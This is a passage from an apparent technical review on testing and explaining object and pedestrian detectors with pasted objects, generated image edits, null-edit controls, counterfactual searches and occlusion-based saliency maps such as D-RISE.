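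Rosenfeld and colleagues favour feature interference as the explanation. A detector classifies an object from the features in a rectangle that also includes background, and each feature depends on pixels well beyond the rectangle. They illustrated this with a partly hidden cat that YOLOv3 had labelled a zebra. Blacking out everything outside the cat's box left the label unchanged. Also blacking out the non-cat pixels inside the box changed it to "cat", and then filling the area outside the box with random noise changed it to "dog". Pixels inside and outside the box can therefore both affect the label. However, this is only one picture, and a cat surrounded by black or noise is an unusual image.

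The experiment has no null edit and uses only plain pasting, so it can't separate the effect of an elephant from the effect of a cut-out. Rosenfeld and colleagues also copied objects to other places within the same photograph and still got strange labels. The foot of a copied cow near a television, for example, was labelled a remote control. Differences in camera and light are therefore unlikely to explain all the errors, but the cut edges still could. A useful control would be to paste an elephant-shaped patch of wallpaper or carpet at the same positions. If the cup went undetected just as often, the effect would not depend on the pasted object being an elephant.

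A pedestrian pasted into a street scene may be easy to detect and still cause the detector to miss someone nearby. Experiments that add a person should therefore also record the target response of everyone else in the image.

### Searching for failures by inserting objects

Software testers can turn this side effect into an automatic test. Wang and Su (2019), in *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems*, assume that if an inserted object covers no other object, the detector's output for the rest of the image should stay the same. The test needs no human labels because the output for the original image serves as the reference. It ignores the box around the inserted object because poor blending could easily affect it.

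Wang and Su's program, MetaOD, cut 5,843 objects out of 1,000 COCO images and kept the largest 10%. It chose objects that resembled those already in the background image and resized them to match. It then pasted them close to existing objects, because this had caused more errors in a trial. In the trial, Wang and Su inserted a bird into 50 images and tested eight detectors. Placing the bird at random caused 1,454 errors in 14,850 composites (9.8%), and placing it near another object caused 2,529 (17.0%). This is consistent with feature interference, though objects that are close together also compete more often in non-maximum suppression.

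The main test used 500 background images, commercial services from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft, and four publicly available detectors. Wang and Su report errors in 38,345 of 292,206 composites, or 13.1%. That rate is somewhat too high because it includes 9,386 extra composites that all contain errors by design. Whenever a composite caused an error, MetaOD moved the object towards the centre of the scene and kept the new position if the error persisted. Without these extra composites, the error rate is 10.2% (28,959 of 282,820), ranging from 8.4% to 12.3% across the eight detectors.

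Even the lower figure counts inconsistencies, which are not necessarily mistakes. If the detector had mistaken a lamp post for a person and the insertion removed that box, the test would record an error even though the output had improved. The test also records an error when a person's score drops just below the threshold. Wang and Su checked about 800 cases by hand, and all the failures they found were missing or spurious objects, not wrong labels or badly placed boxes. In one street scene, a cyclist and several cars disappeared from the output after MetaOD inserted another vehicle.

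MetaOD tried to show that its composites looked natural by comparing the edge directions in each composite with those in the background image. The overlap was 98% or more, compared with under 50% for two random photographs. However, nearly all of a composite is unchanged background, so even a crude paste would score well. A null edit, such as inserting a patch of the same road or sky and counting how often the detector's output changed, would have been more informative.

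Several recent tests use an image generator to draw the new object into the scene, which avoids a cut-out edge but may alter other things. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) includes tests of Grounding DINO, a detector that looks for whatever a text prompt describes. It was given the prompt "object on the street" and tested on robots drawn at random places on a road. Its misses clustered in particular parts of the image, which suggests that location mattered more than the type of object. Although the generator received the same prompt each time, it may have drawn different robots. Pasting one cut-out robot at every position would keep its appearance the same.

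*MObI* (2025) tested something closer to a null edit by replacing 372 objects in driving scenes with generated versions of the same objects. A detector that combines camera images with laser measurements did slightly worse on the replacements, and its boxes around the untouched objects stayed almost identical. The edits disrupted detection much less than the elephant did, but the replacements suited their scenes, and the detector and editing method were also different. *Semantic Robustness Probing via Inpainting* (Steckhan, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that runs a detector before and after each generated edit and displays the change. The paper demonstrates it on hands near circular saws, so it doesn't yet provide evidence about pedestrians.

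### Pedestrians in real street scenes

Researchers have developed methods for placing pedestrians convincingly in street photographs, mainly to produce training images. These methods are also useful for explanation experiments. Some of the researchers' comparisons are controlled, but they used them to answer a different question.

Size and position have to agree. On flat ground, a person's height in the image is proportional to how far their feet are below the horizon, so one straight line links the two for people of similar height. Chen, Ouyang and colleagues (2019), in *A Shape Transformation-based Dataset Augmentation Framework for Pedestrian Detection*, give the line for the Caltech images, which are 480 pixels high:

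height of the box = 1.15 × row of the feet − 194.24

With rows numbered from the top of the image, a person whose feet are at row 250 should be about 93 pixels tall, and one whose feet are at row 300 should be about 151. Someone 151 pixels tall at row 250 would look like a giant or appear to float, so the new street might not be the cause of a drop in the detector's response.

*MixedPeds* (Cheung, Wong and colleagues, 2018) estimates this line for unlabelled street images by running an existing detector, keeping only its most confident boxes and fitting a line to their heights and foot positions. It uses the line to work out the camera angle, and the same boxes to map where people usually stand. It then renders 3D human figures at likely positions and sets each figure's brightness from the pixels around its feet, so that a figure in the shade comes out darker. The clothing colours follow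 those of the detected people.

Cheung and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on these images and tested it on three sets of real images. They repeated the training without the techniques for realistic rendering and again with people at random positions. The table gives the average precision.

| Training images | Caltech | KITTI | ETHZ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 25.3% | 49.0% | 53.0% |
| Without the rendering techniques | 22.1% | 45.4% | 48.3% |
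| Random positions | 15.4% | 31.0% | 43.9% |

Position mattered more than rendering on all three, possibly because a detector trained on people in the sky or on car roofs learns to accept person-like shapes there. But Cheung and colleagues trained a new detector for every row, so the results show which training images are useful, not how a finished detector would respond if someone moved a pedestrian from the pavement to a car roof.

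Chen and colleagues start from photographs of real pedestrians instead of 3D figures. They bend one person into the outline of another, allowing more change in the legs than in the upper body, where large changes look unnatural. A network then predicts a blending map for the compositing formula. Inside the body, the map's values range from 0.8 to 1.2 and can vary by pixel. At 0.8, the coat's brightness rises from 40 to 68 because the formula mixes in a fifth of the road's brightness of 180. At 1.2, the formula gives 1.2 × 40 − 0.2 × 180 = 12, so the coat becomes darker and stands out more.

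In a step-by-step comparison on Caltech images, adding the blending map to the training method lowered the detector's log-average miss rate from 8.56% to 7.73%. Chen and colleagues lowered it further, to 7.49%, by training the network to produce pedestrians that are hard for another classifier to recognize. Such pedestrians make sense as training data but would ruin an explanation experiment, because if the blending itself makes a person harder to recognize, a lower response in a new street is little evidence of the street's effect.

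Vobecký, Hurych and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Dummies for Urban Dataset Augmentation*, come closest to separating the person from the scene. Their program, DummyNet, takes a pose, a picture that sets the person's appearance, and a background. It generates a person, estimates a mask with values between 0 and 1, and blends the person into the background with the formula above. They developed it to produce training data but also hope to use such images to test finished systems.

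In an experiment on night images, they varied its inputs one at a time. For each version, they trained a small classifier to decide whether a cropped image shows a person. The training images contained generated people but no real ones. The miss rates below are for a threshold at which 1% of the crops without a person cause a false alarm.

| Generated people in the training images | Miss rate |
|---|---|
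| Full method | 70.6% |
| Simple polygon around the body as the mask | 77.0% |
| One appearance for everyone | 87.5% |
| Everyone generated on one background, then pasted onto others | 87.7% |
| One pose for everyone | 89.1% |

The fourth row measures the value of fitting people to their surroundings, because the backgrounds in those training images varied but the generator had not adapted the people to them. Like Cheung and colleagues, Vobecký and colleagues trained a new model each time. A classifier trained on only one pose will probably miss people in other poses, but that is no evidence of how much pose matters to a detector with ordinary training.

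DummyNet redraws the person to suit each background. This helps the person blend in, but it is a problem for testing context because the person's appearance changes slightly along with the scene. An experimenter could instead generate the person once and paste that fixed image into every scene, though it would blend in less well.

### Paste marks and how to rule them out

Dwibedi, Misra and Hebert (2017) found in *Cut, Paste and Learn* that a detector can learn to rely on the marks that pasting leaves. To avoid photographing particular groceries, such as one brand of cereal, in many kitchens, they pasted pictures of the products onto photographs of rooms. They trained Faster R-CNN to recognize the products from these composites and tested it on real photographs of 11 products in kitchens.

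| Blending in the training images | Mean average precision on real photographs |
|---|---|
| None | 65.9 |
| Blurred edges | 68.9 |
| Poisson | 58.4 |
| A mixture of methods | 72.4 |
| A mixture, with each scene repeated in several methods | 73.7 |

Dwibedi and colleagues explain the weak result for plain pasting by saying that the detector learns from artefacts at the pasted edges, which real photographs lack, rather than from the product's appearance. They therefore build the same scene several times, keeping the product in the same place and changing only the blending. The edges then vary while the label stays the same, which makes them poor predictors of the label. Variety seems to matter more than smoothness, since Poisson blending alone did worse than no blending. Poisson blending also changes colours, which may have hurt performance because the task depends on telling similar packages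 apart.

A pasted edge may count as evidence of an object for a detector trained on cut-and-paste images and raise its response, while the same edge may lower the response of a detector trained only on ordinary photographs or have no effect. The experimenter therefore needs to know how the detector was trained. Cut-and-paste training has remained in use. *A High-Resolution Dataset for Instance Detection with Multi-View Instance Capture* (2023) applies it to five detectors as a strong baseline.

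The same remedy works for testing a finished detector. The experimenter makes every composite, including the null edits, with several blending methods and compares the results. The table extends the invented example of person A.

| Blending | Back in the shopping street | At the hedge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.86 | 0.78 | −0.08 |
| Feathered | 0.88 | 0.79 | −0.09 |
| Poisson | 0.84 | 0.77 | −0.07 |

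The three differences are nearly equal even though feathering removes the sharp outline, so the outline is unlikely to be the cause. Plain pasting keeps the coat but changes its contrast, while Poisson blending roughly keeps the contrast but changes the coat, so neither change easily explains a drop that appears with both methods. If the differences had been −0.08, −0.01 and 0.02, the sharp outline would be the most likely explanation, because it stands out more against the hedge than in the street where the photographer found person A.

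Agreement between the methods can't rule out faults they share. All three leave out the person's shadow on the ground, keep the direction of the original light on their face and clothes, and use the same mask, which may have cut off some hair or a bag strap. To test for these faults, the experimenter can paste person A into a second shopping street, photographed in the same light as the hedge. If the response there stays near 0.86, pasting the person into another photograph does little to lower it, and the drop at the hedge probably comes from the scene. If the response falls to 0.78 there too, the hedge did not cause the drop.

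The hedge might also happen to match the person's coat. The experimenter can attribute the drop to hedges in general only if it recurs with other people and other hedges. Even then, the cause could be the leaves behind the body or the lack of a pavement.

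## Editing pedestrians and weather with image generators

An image generator can draw the shadow that a pasted pedestrian lacks. It can also change a coat, add an umbrella or make a dry street wet. But a generator that adds an umbrella may also redraw the hand, the face and the wall behind them, and the detector may respond to any of these changes.

### How a generator redraws part of a photograph

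Most current image editors are diffusion models. Developers add random noise to photographs and train a neural network to predict the noise. At each noise level,

noisy pixel = √k × original pixel + √(1 − k) × noise

where k falls from 1 (the clean photograph) towards 0 (pure noise). At k = 0.9, the original has a weight of 0.95 and the noise a weight of 0.32. At k = 0.1, the weights are the other way round. The trained network can start from noise, predict it, subtract a small part, and repeat this until a clean picture remains.

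To edit a photograph, the program adds noise up to a middle level and then removes it. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) calls this "perturb-and-denoise". With little noise, a coat keeps its colour and folds, but the edit may not take effect. Adding a lot of noise can turn a raincoat into a dress, but may also change the person's pose.

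The text instruction steers the removal of the noise. At each step, the network predicts the noise once with the text and once without it, and the program exaggerates the difference:

guided prediction = (1 + w) × prediction with text − w × prediction without text

Suppose the two predictions for a pixel are 0.30 and 0.20. With w = 3, the guided prediction is 1.20 − 0.60 = 0.60.

The surrounding pixels also guide image generation. A mask marks the region to change, and after each step the program replaces everything outside the mask with the original photograph, with noise added to match the current step. The network can therefore fit the light and edges of the new pixels to the real street.

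The experimenter needs no 3D model, because the image generator has learned from captioned photographs what umbrellas, coats and wet roads look like. *AutoMT* (2025), a method for testing driving systems, uses one generator to add objects inside a mask and another to apply instructions such as "make it rainy" to the whole image. Text instructions are less precise than a simulator's settings. "Dense fog" may produce a visibility of 50 metres in one edited street and 150 in the next.

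### Six attributes and thirteen networks

The published tests that feed edited images to detectors seem to concern mostly cars and other objects, not pedestrians' clothes or bags. The most fully documented experiment with such edits tests segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel. In *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) edited photographs from Pascal VOC, which has 20 object classes, and COCO-Stuff, which has 172 classes. They changed the colour or material of one object, or the weather or style of the whole image, in these steps:

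1. A vision-language model, which takes images and text, describes the photograph, for example as "a photo of a white horse on the grass".
2. A language model changes one part of the description, such as the colour.
3. The program works out the noise from which the generator would recreate the original photograph.
4. The generator runs twice from this noise, once with the old description and once with the new one. The program copies internal features from the first run into the second to preserve the layout.
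5. For colour and material, the program concentrates the effect of the changed word inside the object's mask and restores the original outside it.
6. An added network, ControlNet, holds the outlines to the original pixel labels, so that nobody has to label the edited image again.

The fifth step uses the generator's attention maps, which record how strongly each word affects each part of the image. With A as the changed word's average share of the attention inside the mask, the program adjusts the noisy image to reduce

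L = (1 − A)²

Raising A from 0.6 to 0.9 lowers L from 0.16 to 0.01.

To change the other two attributes, size and position, Yin and colleagues shrank or moved the object and used a generator to fill the gap it left.

The score is the IoU between predicted and true pixels, averaged over the classes. The table gives the mean score of the 13 networks tested, in per cent.

| Images | Pascal VOC | COCO-Stuff |
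|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.43 | 44.58 |
| Regenerated without an edit | 83.19 | 43.89 |
| New colour | 80.47 | 41.92 |
| New material | 60.04 | 39.15 |
| New weather | 79.64 | 37.47 |
| New style | 76.15 | 35.59 |

Compared with the null edit in the second row, a new material lowers the Pascal VOC score by 23.15 points and a new colour lowers it by 2.72. The new material lowers the score of every network, by between 14.1 points (OVSeg) and 32.4 points (GCNet). Yin and colleagues suspect that the networks rely heavily on surface texture.

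Their conclusion that all the networks are more vulnerable to changes of material than to other appearance changes is true on Pascal VOC but not on COCO-Stuff, where a new style lowered the scores of all 13 networks more than a new material did. One possible reason is that scores on COCO-Stuff also cover sky, grass and other surroundings, which a new style alters but a new material for one object does not.

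The material edits can also turn a person into a statue, because the materials include metal, wood and stone. A network that stops labelling the figure as a person may then be right, but the score counts this as an error. For pedestrians, it would be better to change the clothing from cotton to leather or waterproof fabric.

Regeneration has a negligible effect compared with the material edits but not the colour edits, though Yin and colleagues describe it as negligible compared with both. For colour, the average loss from regeneration alone is 1.24 points on Pascal VOC, almost half the further loss of 2.72 from the new colour. One network, X-Decoder, lost 2.63 points from regeneration and only another 1.31 from the new colour, so the null edit has to be run separately for every network.

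This null edit may also be too easy a test. The program computed the noise so that the old description would recreate the photograph, so we should expect a faithful copy. A harder test would redraw the same object in its existing colour from fresh random noise.

The size and position experiments include no null edit. The average Pascal VOC score for the objects fell from 72.76 to 69.65 in the more harmful of the two reported size settings, and to 69.45 in the more harmful position setting. Part of each roughly three-point drop could come from repainting the gap the object left behind. Repainting a patch of background beside an unmoved object would give an estimate of how much.

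### Filtering out the hard cases

To remove poor edits, Yin and colleagues used CLIP to compare the change in the image with the change in the text, and discarded images where the two disagreed. People also picked the best images. These filters could remove correct edits that are unusual, but they don't depend on a segmentation network succeeding.

Another filter runs a separate segmentation network on the edited image and excludes pixels where that network's error is more than twice, or less than half, the average for their class in real photographs. This removes some badly edited areas, but it can also remove pixels that the edit made hard to segment. The equivalent in a pedestrian experiment would be to discard every umbrella image in which a second detector misses the person. If both detectors tend to miss people with umbrellas, the measured effect of umbrellas would shrink. Yin and colleagues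 recognize that useful edits also cause large errors, and they chose these limits to avoid filtering too much.

### What the falls mean for a detector

A 23-point drop in pixel labelling does not predict how much detection will worsen. Suppose a person in a patterned raincoat is 100 pixels tall, and a segmentation network misses the middle of the coat. The pixel IoU may fall to 0.6, but a detector could still draw a perfect box because the head and shoes mark the ends of the body. A detector's confidence can also fall while the person's outline remains easy to trace. The averages also don't show how much the labelling of people worsened, because they combine all classes. With 20 classes, a fall of 20 points for people alone would lower the average by one point.

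For the appearance edits, Yin and colleagues chose images in which the largest object fills more than 20% of the picture, whereas a pedestrian 150 pixels tall and 60 wide fills at most about 0.4% of a 1,920 by 1,080 image. The attributes may rank differently at that size, because little of a coat's texture is visible.

Running a pedestrian detector on the edited images that contain people could narrow the gap. The masks already give the true bounding boxes, so the target response would be easy to calculate, at least for people close to the camera.

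Boreiko, Hein and Metzen (2024) tested detectors on cars rather than pedestrians in *Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation*. They placed pictures of two cars on a road in 1,200 arrangements and had a generator draw everything around them. For each arrangement, they made nine images from different random noise and took the median result, to keep one strange background from skewing it. In one example, hiding slightly more of a blue car lowered the YOLOv5n detector's confidence in it from 32% to 0%.

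Boreiko and colleagues also checked whether editing had changed the cars. An ordinary inpainting model, which fills in the missing part of an image, often drew extra bodywork and made the car bigger. ControlNet on its own sometimes changed the car's colour. They combined the two models and used intersection over union (IoU) to compare each car's outline before and after editing. The same check would reveal whether a generator had widened a pedestrian's coat while changing its colour.

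### Checking where an edit went

A more general check comes from tests of vision-language models. In *EDCT-Bench*, Ding, Vasa and colleagues (2026) ask a model to explain its answer to a question about an image. They then edit the feature it cited and ask again. If the model said that it recognized a racket by its strings, they replace the strings with a solid surface. This only works if the rest of the picture stays much the same, so a program checks every edit:

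1. A language model reads the instruction and picks out the target object and the type of edit.
2. The program looks for the target in the edited image if the edit added it, and otherwise in the original.
3. A detector finds the target and a segmentation model traces its outline. The program widens the outline slightly to make a mask.
4. The program aligns the two images, because generators can shift or stretch a picture a little.
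5. It marks a pixel as changed if the colour and edges there differ by more than a set amount, or if the local structure is too dissimilar.
6. It calculates the share of changed pixels inside and outside the mask. The edit passes if more than 10% changed inside and less than 30% outside.

Ding and colleagues retry each failed edit once, which fixes about 20% of the failures, and exclude the rest. The main text doesn't give the initial failure rate. If 10 in 100 edits failed at first, about two would pass on the retry and they would exclude the other eight.

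The check matched human judgement fairly well. Two people assessed 128 edits, and the check matched one person's judgement on 115 and the other's on 122, while the two people agreed on 111. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) gives a more direct figure for a related method that removes objects from images. In a manual audit of 141 examples, 87.9% of the edits and their descriptions were correct.

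For pedestrians, a limit that lets an edit change 30% of the pixels outside the mask is too loose. A person may cover 20,000 pixels in a million-pixel image. The edit could then change up to 294,000 pixels elsewhere, almost 15 times the person's area, and could even remove a second pedestrian and still pass. A stricter version would set a separate limit for every other person in the scene.

The test inside the mask is also loose, because it counts changed pixels regardless of what they show. If the mask covers the whole person, a new face counts towards the 10% as much as a new bag does. The mask should therefore cover only the bag, with a much lower limit on changes to the rest of the body.

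A weather edit can't pass any form of this check, since rain should alter the whole street, but it carries the same risk. Yin and colleagues found that an earlier weather generator, GenVal, had altered the layout of streets, and *DriveFlow* (2025) warns that general-purpose editors can move or leave out objects in driving scenes. If the generator erases a pedestrian while adding rain, the detector is right to return no box there, but the experiment records a miss. *AutoWeather4D* (2026) compares small image patches before and after the edit, using a score designed to penalize invented content but allow snow cover and wet reflections. A person should still confirm that each pedestrian is present and in the same pose.

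### Searching for the smallest change

All the edits so far are prescribed: the experimenter names a change, makes it and measures the response. A searched counterfactual works in the other direction. The experimenter names the outcome, such as a missed pedestrian, and a program looks for the smallest change that produces it:

find the x′ closest to x such that f(x′) < threshold and x′ looks realistic

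Here x is the original image and x′ is the changed one. The result can reveal something nobody thought to test, but it can also be impossible to describe.

Suppose a detector gives a person a score of 0.60, and the threshold is 0.50. Suppose also that changing the brightness of one pixel by one step out of 255, in the right direction, lowers the score by 0.00002. Doing this to 10,000 pixels lowers the score by 0.20, to 0.40, and the detector misses the person. Nobody would see a difference between the two images. The altered image is called an adversarial example. The change that produced it doesn't correspond to a coat, a bag or anything else with a name.

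Limiting the search to realistic images helps only partly. In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) point out that a classifier's output also varies erratically between similar realistic images, and that a search for the smallest change can exploit this. Their example is a photograph on the border between "smiling" and "serious". A faint mixture of unrelated changes may be enough to change the classification, but a clear change to the mouth would be a better explanation, even though it is larger. For a pedestrian, the smallest realistic change might combine a slightly darker sleeve, a softer bag edge and different leaves behind the head.

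In *Explaining Low Perception Model Competency with High-Competency Counterfactuals*, Pohland and Tomlin (2025) took 600 images of German speed limit signs on which a classifier was unreliable for one of six known reasons, including poor contrast, noise and an unfamiliar sign. They then searched for similar images on which the classifier's estimated reliability was high. A search that altered pixels directly succeeded for 98% of the images and barely changed their appearance. But the results were less realistic than the faulty originals, scoring 84 compared with 30 on a scale where lower is better. If the search had simply repaired the contrast or removed the noise, the images should have become more realistic.

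Searching within a compressed representation learned from normal images succeeded every time and gave a much better realism score of 8.5. But the resulting images differed far more from the originals, so they no longer showed a minimal change.

Bender and colleagues' method searches with a smoothed copy of the classifier, which removes some of the erratic variations, and checks the result on the original classifier. It then locks what it has changed and searches again. If the first result removes a bow tie, the second cannot alter the bow tie and might remove a hat instead. A version for pedestrian detectors could list candidate causes, and the experimenter could then test each one with a prescribed edit on new scenes.

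### Switching named concepts on and off

Oueslati and colleagues' method, C-VCE, adds a layer of concepts named in advance to the diffusion network. While the network removes noise from a portrait, this layer estimates traits such as whether the person is smiling, is young or has a beard, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The experimenter overrides one value, for example changing "smiling" from 0 to 1, and the network continues removing noise using the new value. A second mechanism finds the parts of the image that most affect the concept and pulls the rest back towards the original.

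In the main comparison, a separate classifier detected the intended attribute after 97.9% of the edits. An older method had a higher success rate, 99.8%, but changed the pixels more, by an average of 0.0227 compared with 0.0156.

C-VCE also aims to respect correlations between features. Oueslati and colleagues tested this by trying to add beards to women, a combination rare in the training portraits. The older method succeeded in 74.8% of cases, often with visible flaws, and C-VCE in 1.3%. When changing a woman to a man, C-VCE removed the make-up but kept the hair length, since some men in the portraits had long hair.

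They count the suppressed beards as a strength, which is reasonable for producing plausible portraits. But it is a fault in an experiment that should change only one property. The experimenter needs images of bearded women to separate the effect of a beard from the effect of gender. Without them, the experimenter is back to comparing bearded men with beardless women.

The same would happen with umbrellas, which people mostly carry in the rain. A generator that reproduces this correlation might fail to draw an umbrella on a dry street, or might darken the sky and wet the road as well, and so reintroduce the confounder.

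Some of the changes that accompany an edit should be kept. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) distinguishes edits that change only the target attribute from edits that also change the attributes it affects. For example, making a man older may also make him bald. Similarly, someone holding an umbrella has a raised arm and a shaded face, which are part of the total effect of carrying it. Rain is not part of that effect, because umbrellas don't cause it. The experimenter has to decide which changes are consequences of the edit and hold the rest fixed, because a generator trained only on how often features appear together can't make this distinction.

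### Side effects and how to catch them

Image editors tend to make unwanted changes to either the object or the background. Yin and colleagues compared their method with six others on changes of colour and material. Two of them, DiffEdit and Blended Latent Diffusion, preserved the background but redrew the object, so changing its colour also changed other features. PnP and MasaCtrl preserved the object's structure but disturbed the background next to it. For colour changes, a measure of perceptual difference inside the edited area was 0.108 for Yin and colleagues' method and between 0.272 and 0.384 for the others. If the object is a pedestrian, redrawing it could change the face or pose along with the coat, while disturbing the background could make the pedestrian's outline clearer or fainter.

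A tight mask reduces unwanted changes. *SketchAssist* (2025) shows that when the mask covers a figure's clothing in a drawing, inpainting can fail to restore the original pose. In photographs, as in drawings, such a mask hides the limbs that show how the person stood.

These editors are especially likely to distort small pedestrians. Many of them build on Stable Diffusion, which works on a compressed image where each cell represents 8 by 8 pixels. A pedestrian 64 pixels tall and 24 wide occupies only 24 cells, too few to preserve a face or a bag strap exactly. The experimenter can enlarge the pedestrian before editing and shrink the result afterwards, but the null edit must then go through the same resizing.

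An experiment that adds an umbrella could combine several controls. Each generator first redraws the masked region without an umbrella, then redraws it with one, using the same mask and the same amount of noise. The detector responses below are invented medians over nine random starts, for a person who gets a response of 0.90 in the original photograph.

| Generator | Redrawn without umbrella | Redrawn with umbrella | Difference |
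|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | 0.66 | −0.19 |
| B | 0.88 | 0.70 | −0.18 |

The generators do different amounts of damage in the null edit, but the measured effect of the umbrella is similar with each. Ding and colleagues also got similar results with two real editors. One vision-language model's consistency score was 0.60 with FLUX.2 Max and 0.61 with Gemini Image. Two generators trained on similar photographs may still make the same mistake, such as turning the head of everyone who holds an umbrella.

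People can catch that mistake by comparing each pair of images and rejecting those in which the head has turned. They shouldn't see the detector's output, or they may look harder for faults when the result surprises them. If the difference shrinks from −0.19 to −0.08 after this check, more than half of the umbrella's apparent effect came from images with turned heads. Using a model for this check is risky, because *EditInspector* (2025) found that the leading vision-language models of the time were poor at judging edits, though newer ones may do better.

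The experimenter can also reverse the edit by removing umbrellas from photographs of people who really carried them. Suppose that adding an umbrella changes the response by −0.19 on average and removing one changes it by +0.15, both measured from the original photographs. If the generator's damage to the image shifts the response by the same amount in both directions, that shift is half the sum, (−0.19 + 0.15) / 2 = −0.02, and the effect of the umbrella is −0.17. If adding and removing umbrellas both lowered the response by 0.10, the whole drop would come from the generator, and the umbrella would have no measurable effect.

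## Covering parts of the body

An experimenter can cover part of a person with a plain patch and measure how far the detector's response falls. This doesn't require an image generator. The experimenter can choose the part in advance, such as the legs, or a program can cover random areas thousands of times and calculate from the responses which parts of the image support the detection.

### From random patches to a heat map

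D-RISE, the method for which Petsiuk and colleagues devised the target response, uses random patches. It adapts a method for image classifiers from *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) and has five steps:

1. Lay a coarse grid over the image, for example 16 by 16 cells. Keep each cell with a probability p, often 0.5, and mark the others for covering.
2. Soften the borders between the cells and shift the grid by a random amount, so that the borders fall in a different place each time.
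3. Multiply the image by this mask. Kept areas stay as they were, and covered areas turn black.
4. Run the detector and record the target response.
5. Repeat this for thousands of masks, then add the masks together, each weighted by its response.

The result is a saliency map. Florez-Zela writes it as

S = 1 / (N × p) × sum over all masks of f(x × Mᵢ) × Mᵢ

where N is the number of masks and Mᵢ is a mask with the value 1 where the image stays visible and 0 where it is black. A given pixel stays visible in about N × p of the masks, so its value in the map is roughly the average response over the masks that leave it visible.

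Suppose, as an invented example, that p is 0.5 and only the upper body and the legs affect the response. The response is 0.80 with both visible, 0.50 with only the upper body, 0.20 with only the legs and 0 with neither. The upper body gets a saliency of (0.80 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.65 and the legs get (0.80 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.50. A patch of sky that has no effect still gets 0.375, the average of all four responses, so only the differences within a map are informative.

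The map also averages over interactions between body parts. In this example, it combines the drop of 0.30 from covering the legs when the upper body is visible with the drop of 0.20 when it isn't.

Petsiuk and colleagues mostly used 5,000 masks per image, which took about 70 seconds with the YOLOv3 detector and 170 with Faster R-CNN. They could also draw maps for objects the detector had missed, because any box can be the target. For one missed backpack, the map highlighted the straps, so the network had responded to part of the backpack even though it didn't report it.

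The D-RISE paper tests the method on a case where the correct explanation is known. It uses a YOLOv3 detector trained on photographs in which a blue dot marked the top left corner of every box around a fire hydrant. When the dot was moved to a place with no hydrant, the detector could report a hydrant there, and the D-RISE map correctly highlighted the dot.

### Where the evidence is and which property matters

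A heat map works well for the dot because the cause of the error is in one place. A person's height has no single location, so a tall person and a short one could have the same map, brightest on the upper body, even if the detector's response was 0.92 for one and 0.80 for the other. Fog covers the whole image, so no bright region would reveal its effect either.

A saliency map also doesn't show which property of a bright region matters to the detector. If the torso is bright on the map, the detector could be responding to the coat's colour, its outline or its contrast with the road. Recolouring the coat would test one of these explanations. Saliency maps are useful for deciding where to make such an edit. For example, the average map for sinks was bright above the basin, and Petsiuk and colleagues realized that the detector was using the tap. Erasing taps from photographs would confirm this.

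### Four regions of the body

In *Semantically Grounded Explainability for Pedestrian Detection Using Anatomical Proportions and Grid-Based Visualization*, Galdi and Giot, of the French research institute EURECOM and the University of Bordeaux, covered named regions of the body instead of random ones. They based the regions on the body proportions in Leonardo da Vinci's Vitruvian Man. The head is the top eighth of a person's true box, the upper body the top half, the lower body the bottom half and the legs the bottom quarter. They covered one region at a time by replacing its pixels with their local average colour.

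The images came from P-DESTRE, a set of drone videos of people on university campuses. The detector, Cascade Mask R-CNN, was trained on CrowdHuman, a collection of crowd scenes, and used a confidence threshold of 0.3.

| Covered region | Share of the box | People found | Boxes that were correct | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 57.38% | 90.28% | 86.51% |
| Head | 1/8 | 55.09% | 87.45% | 81.98% |
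| Legs | 1/4 | 54.53% | 86.26% | 79.83% |
| Lower body | 1/2 | 49.74% | 80.52% | 68.37% |
| Upper body | 1/2 | 30.22% | 59.96% | 35.25% |

Galdi and Giot emphasize average precision, but their figures are hard to interpret. Average precision is normally the area under a curve of precision against recall, and this area can't exceed the highest recall. An average precision of 86.51% doesn't fit a recall of 57.38%, so they may have calculated the two figures with different thresholds. The share of people found is a safer measure.

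Covering the upper body lowers the share of people found by 27.2 percentage points, and covering the lower body lowers it by 7.6. This is the fairest comparison because both patches cover half the box. Covering the head lowers the share by 2.3 points and covering the legs lowers it by 2.9, but those patches are smaller.

Galdi and Giot would have to cover the torso alone to measure its effect. The head is part of the upper body, but subtracting the head's 2.3 from the upper body's 27.2 would not give the torso's effect, because the detector may manage with either the head or the shoulders visible. When the drone's camera looks down on people, their heads and shoulders also fill more of the box than Leonardo's proportions suggest.

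Some of the people counted as missed may have received a badly fitting box. If the detector draws a perfect box around the visible half of a person, its IoU with the full box is only 0.5. If the box is slightly worse, the test records both a miss and a false alarm. Precision can be used to estimate how often this could have happened. For every 1,000 people, covering the upper body adds about 272 misses and 140 false alarms, and covering the lower body adds 76 misses and 58 false alarms. Even if each extra false alarm was a badly fitting box around a different person, at least 132 people without a visible upper body got no box at all, compared with 18 without a visible lower body, so the upper body would still matter more.

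### Covered pixels and deleted activations

All the numbers in the table come from covering pixels in the input image. Galdi and Giot also made heat maps with Ablation-CAM, which removes information inside the network instead. A layer of the network produces many feature maps, each a coarse picture of where a certain pattern occurs. Ablation-CAM sets each feature map to zero across the whole image and measures how far the detector's score falls. It then adds the feature maps together, giving more weight to those whose removal lowered the score more.

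For fully visible people, the average heat map is brightest on the legs, but covering the legs has little effect on the share of people found. Galdi and Giot conclude that the two halves of the body have complementary roles and that heat maps may overemphasize the most active regions. When they covered the legs or the lower body, the heat map became brighter on the upper body. This suggests that the upper body can largely substitute for the legs, but the table shows that the lower body is a poor substitute for the upper body.

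The two methods may also disagree because a feature map's value at the legs depends on pixels well outside them, so a bright spot there doesn't prove that the leg pixels matter. The average D-RISE map for people, which is made by covering pixels, was brightest on the upper body. Petsiuk and colleagues used different detectors and ordinary photographs, so this only loosely supports the result in the table.

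### Testing a map by deleting pixels

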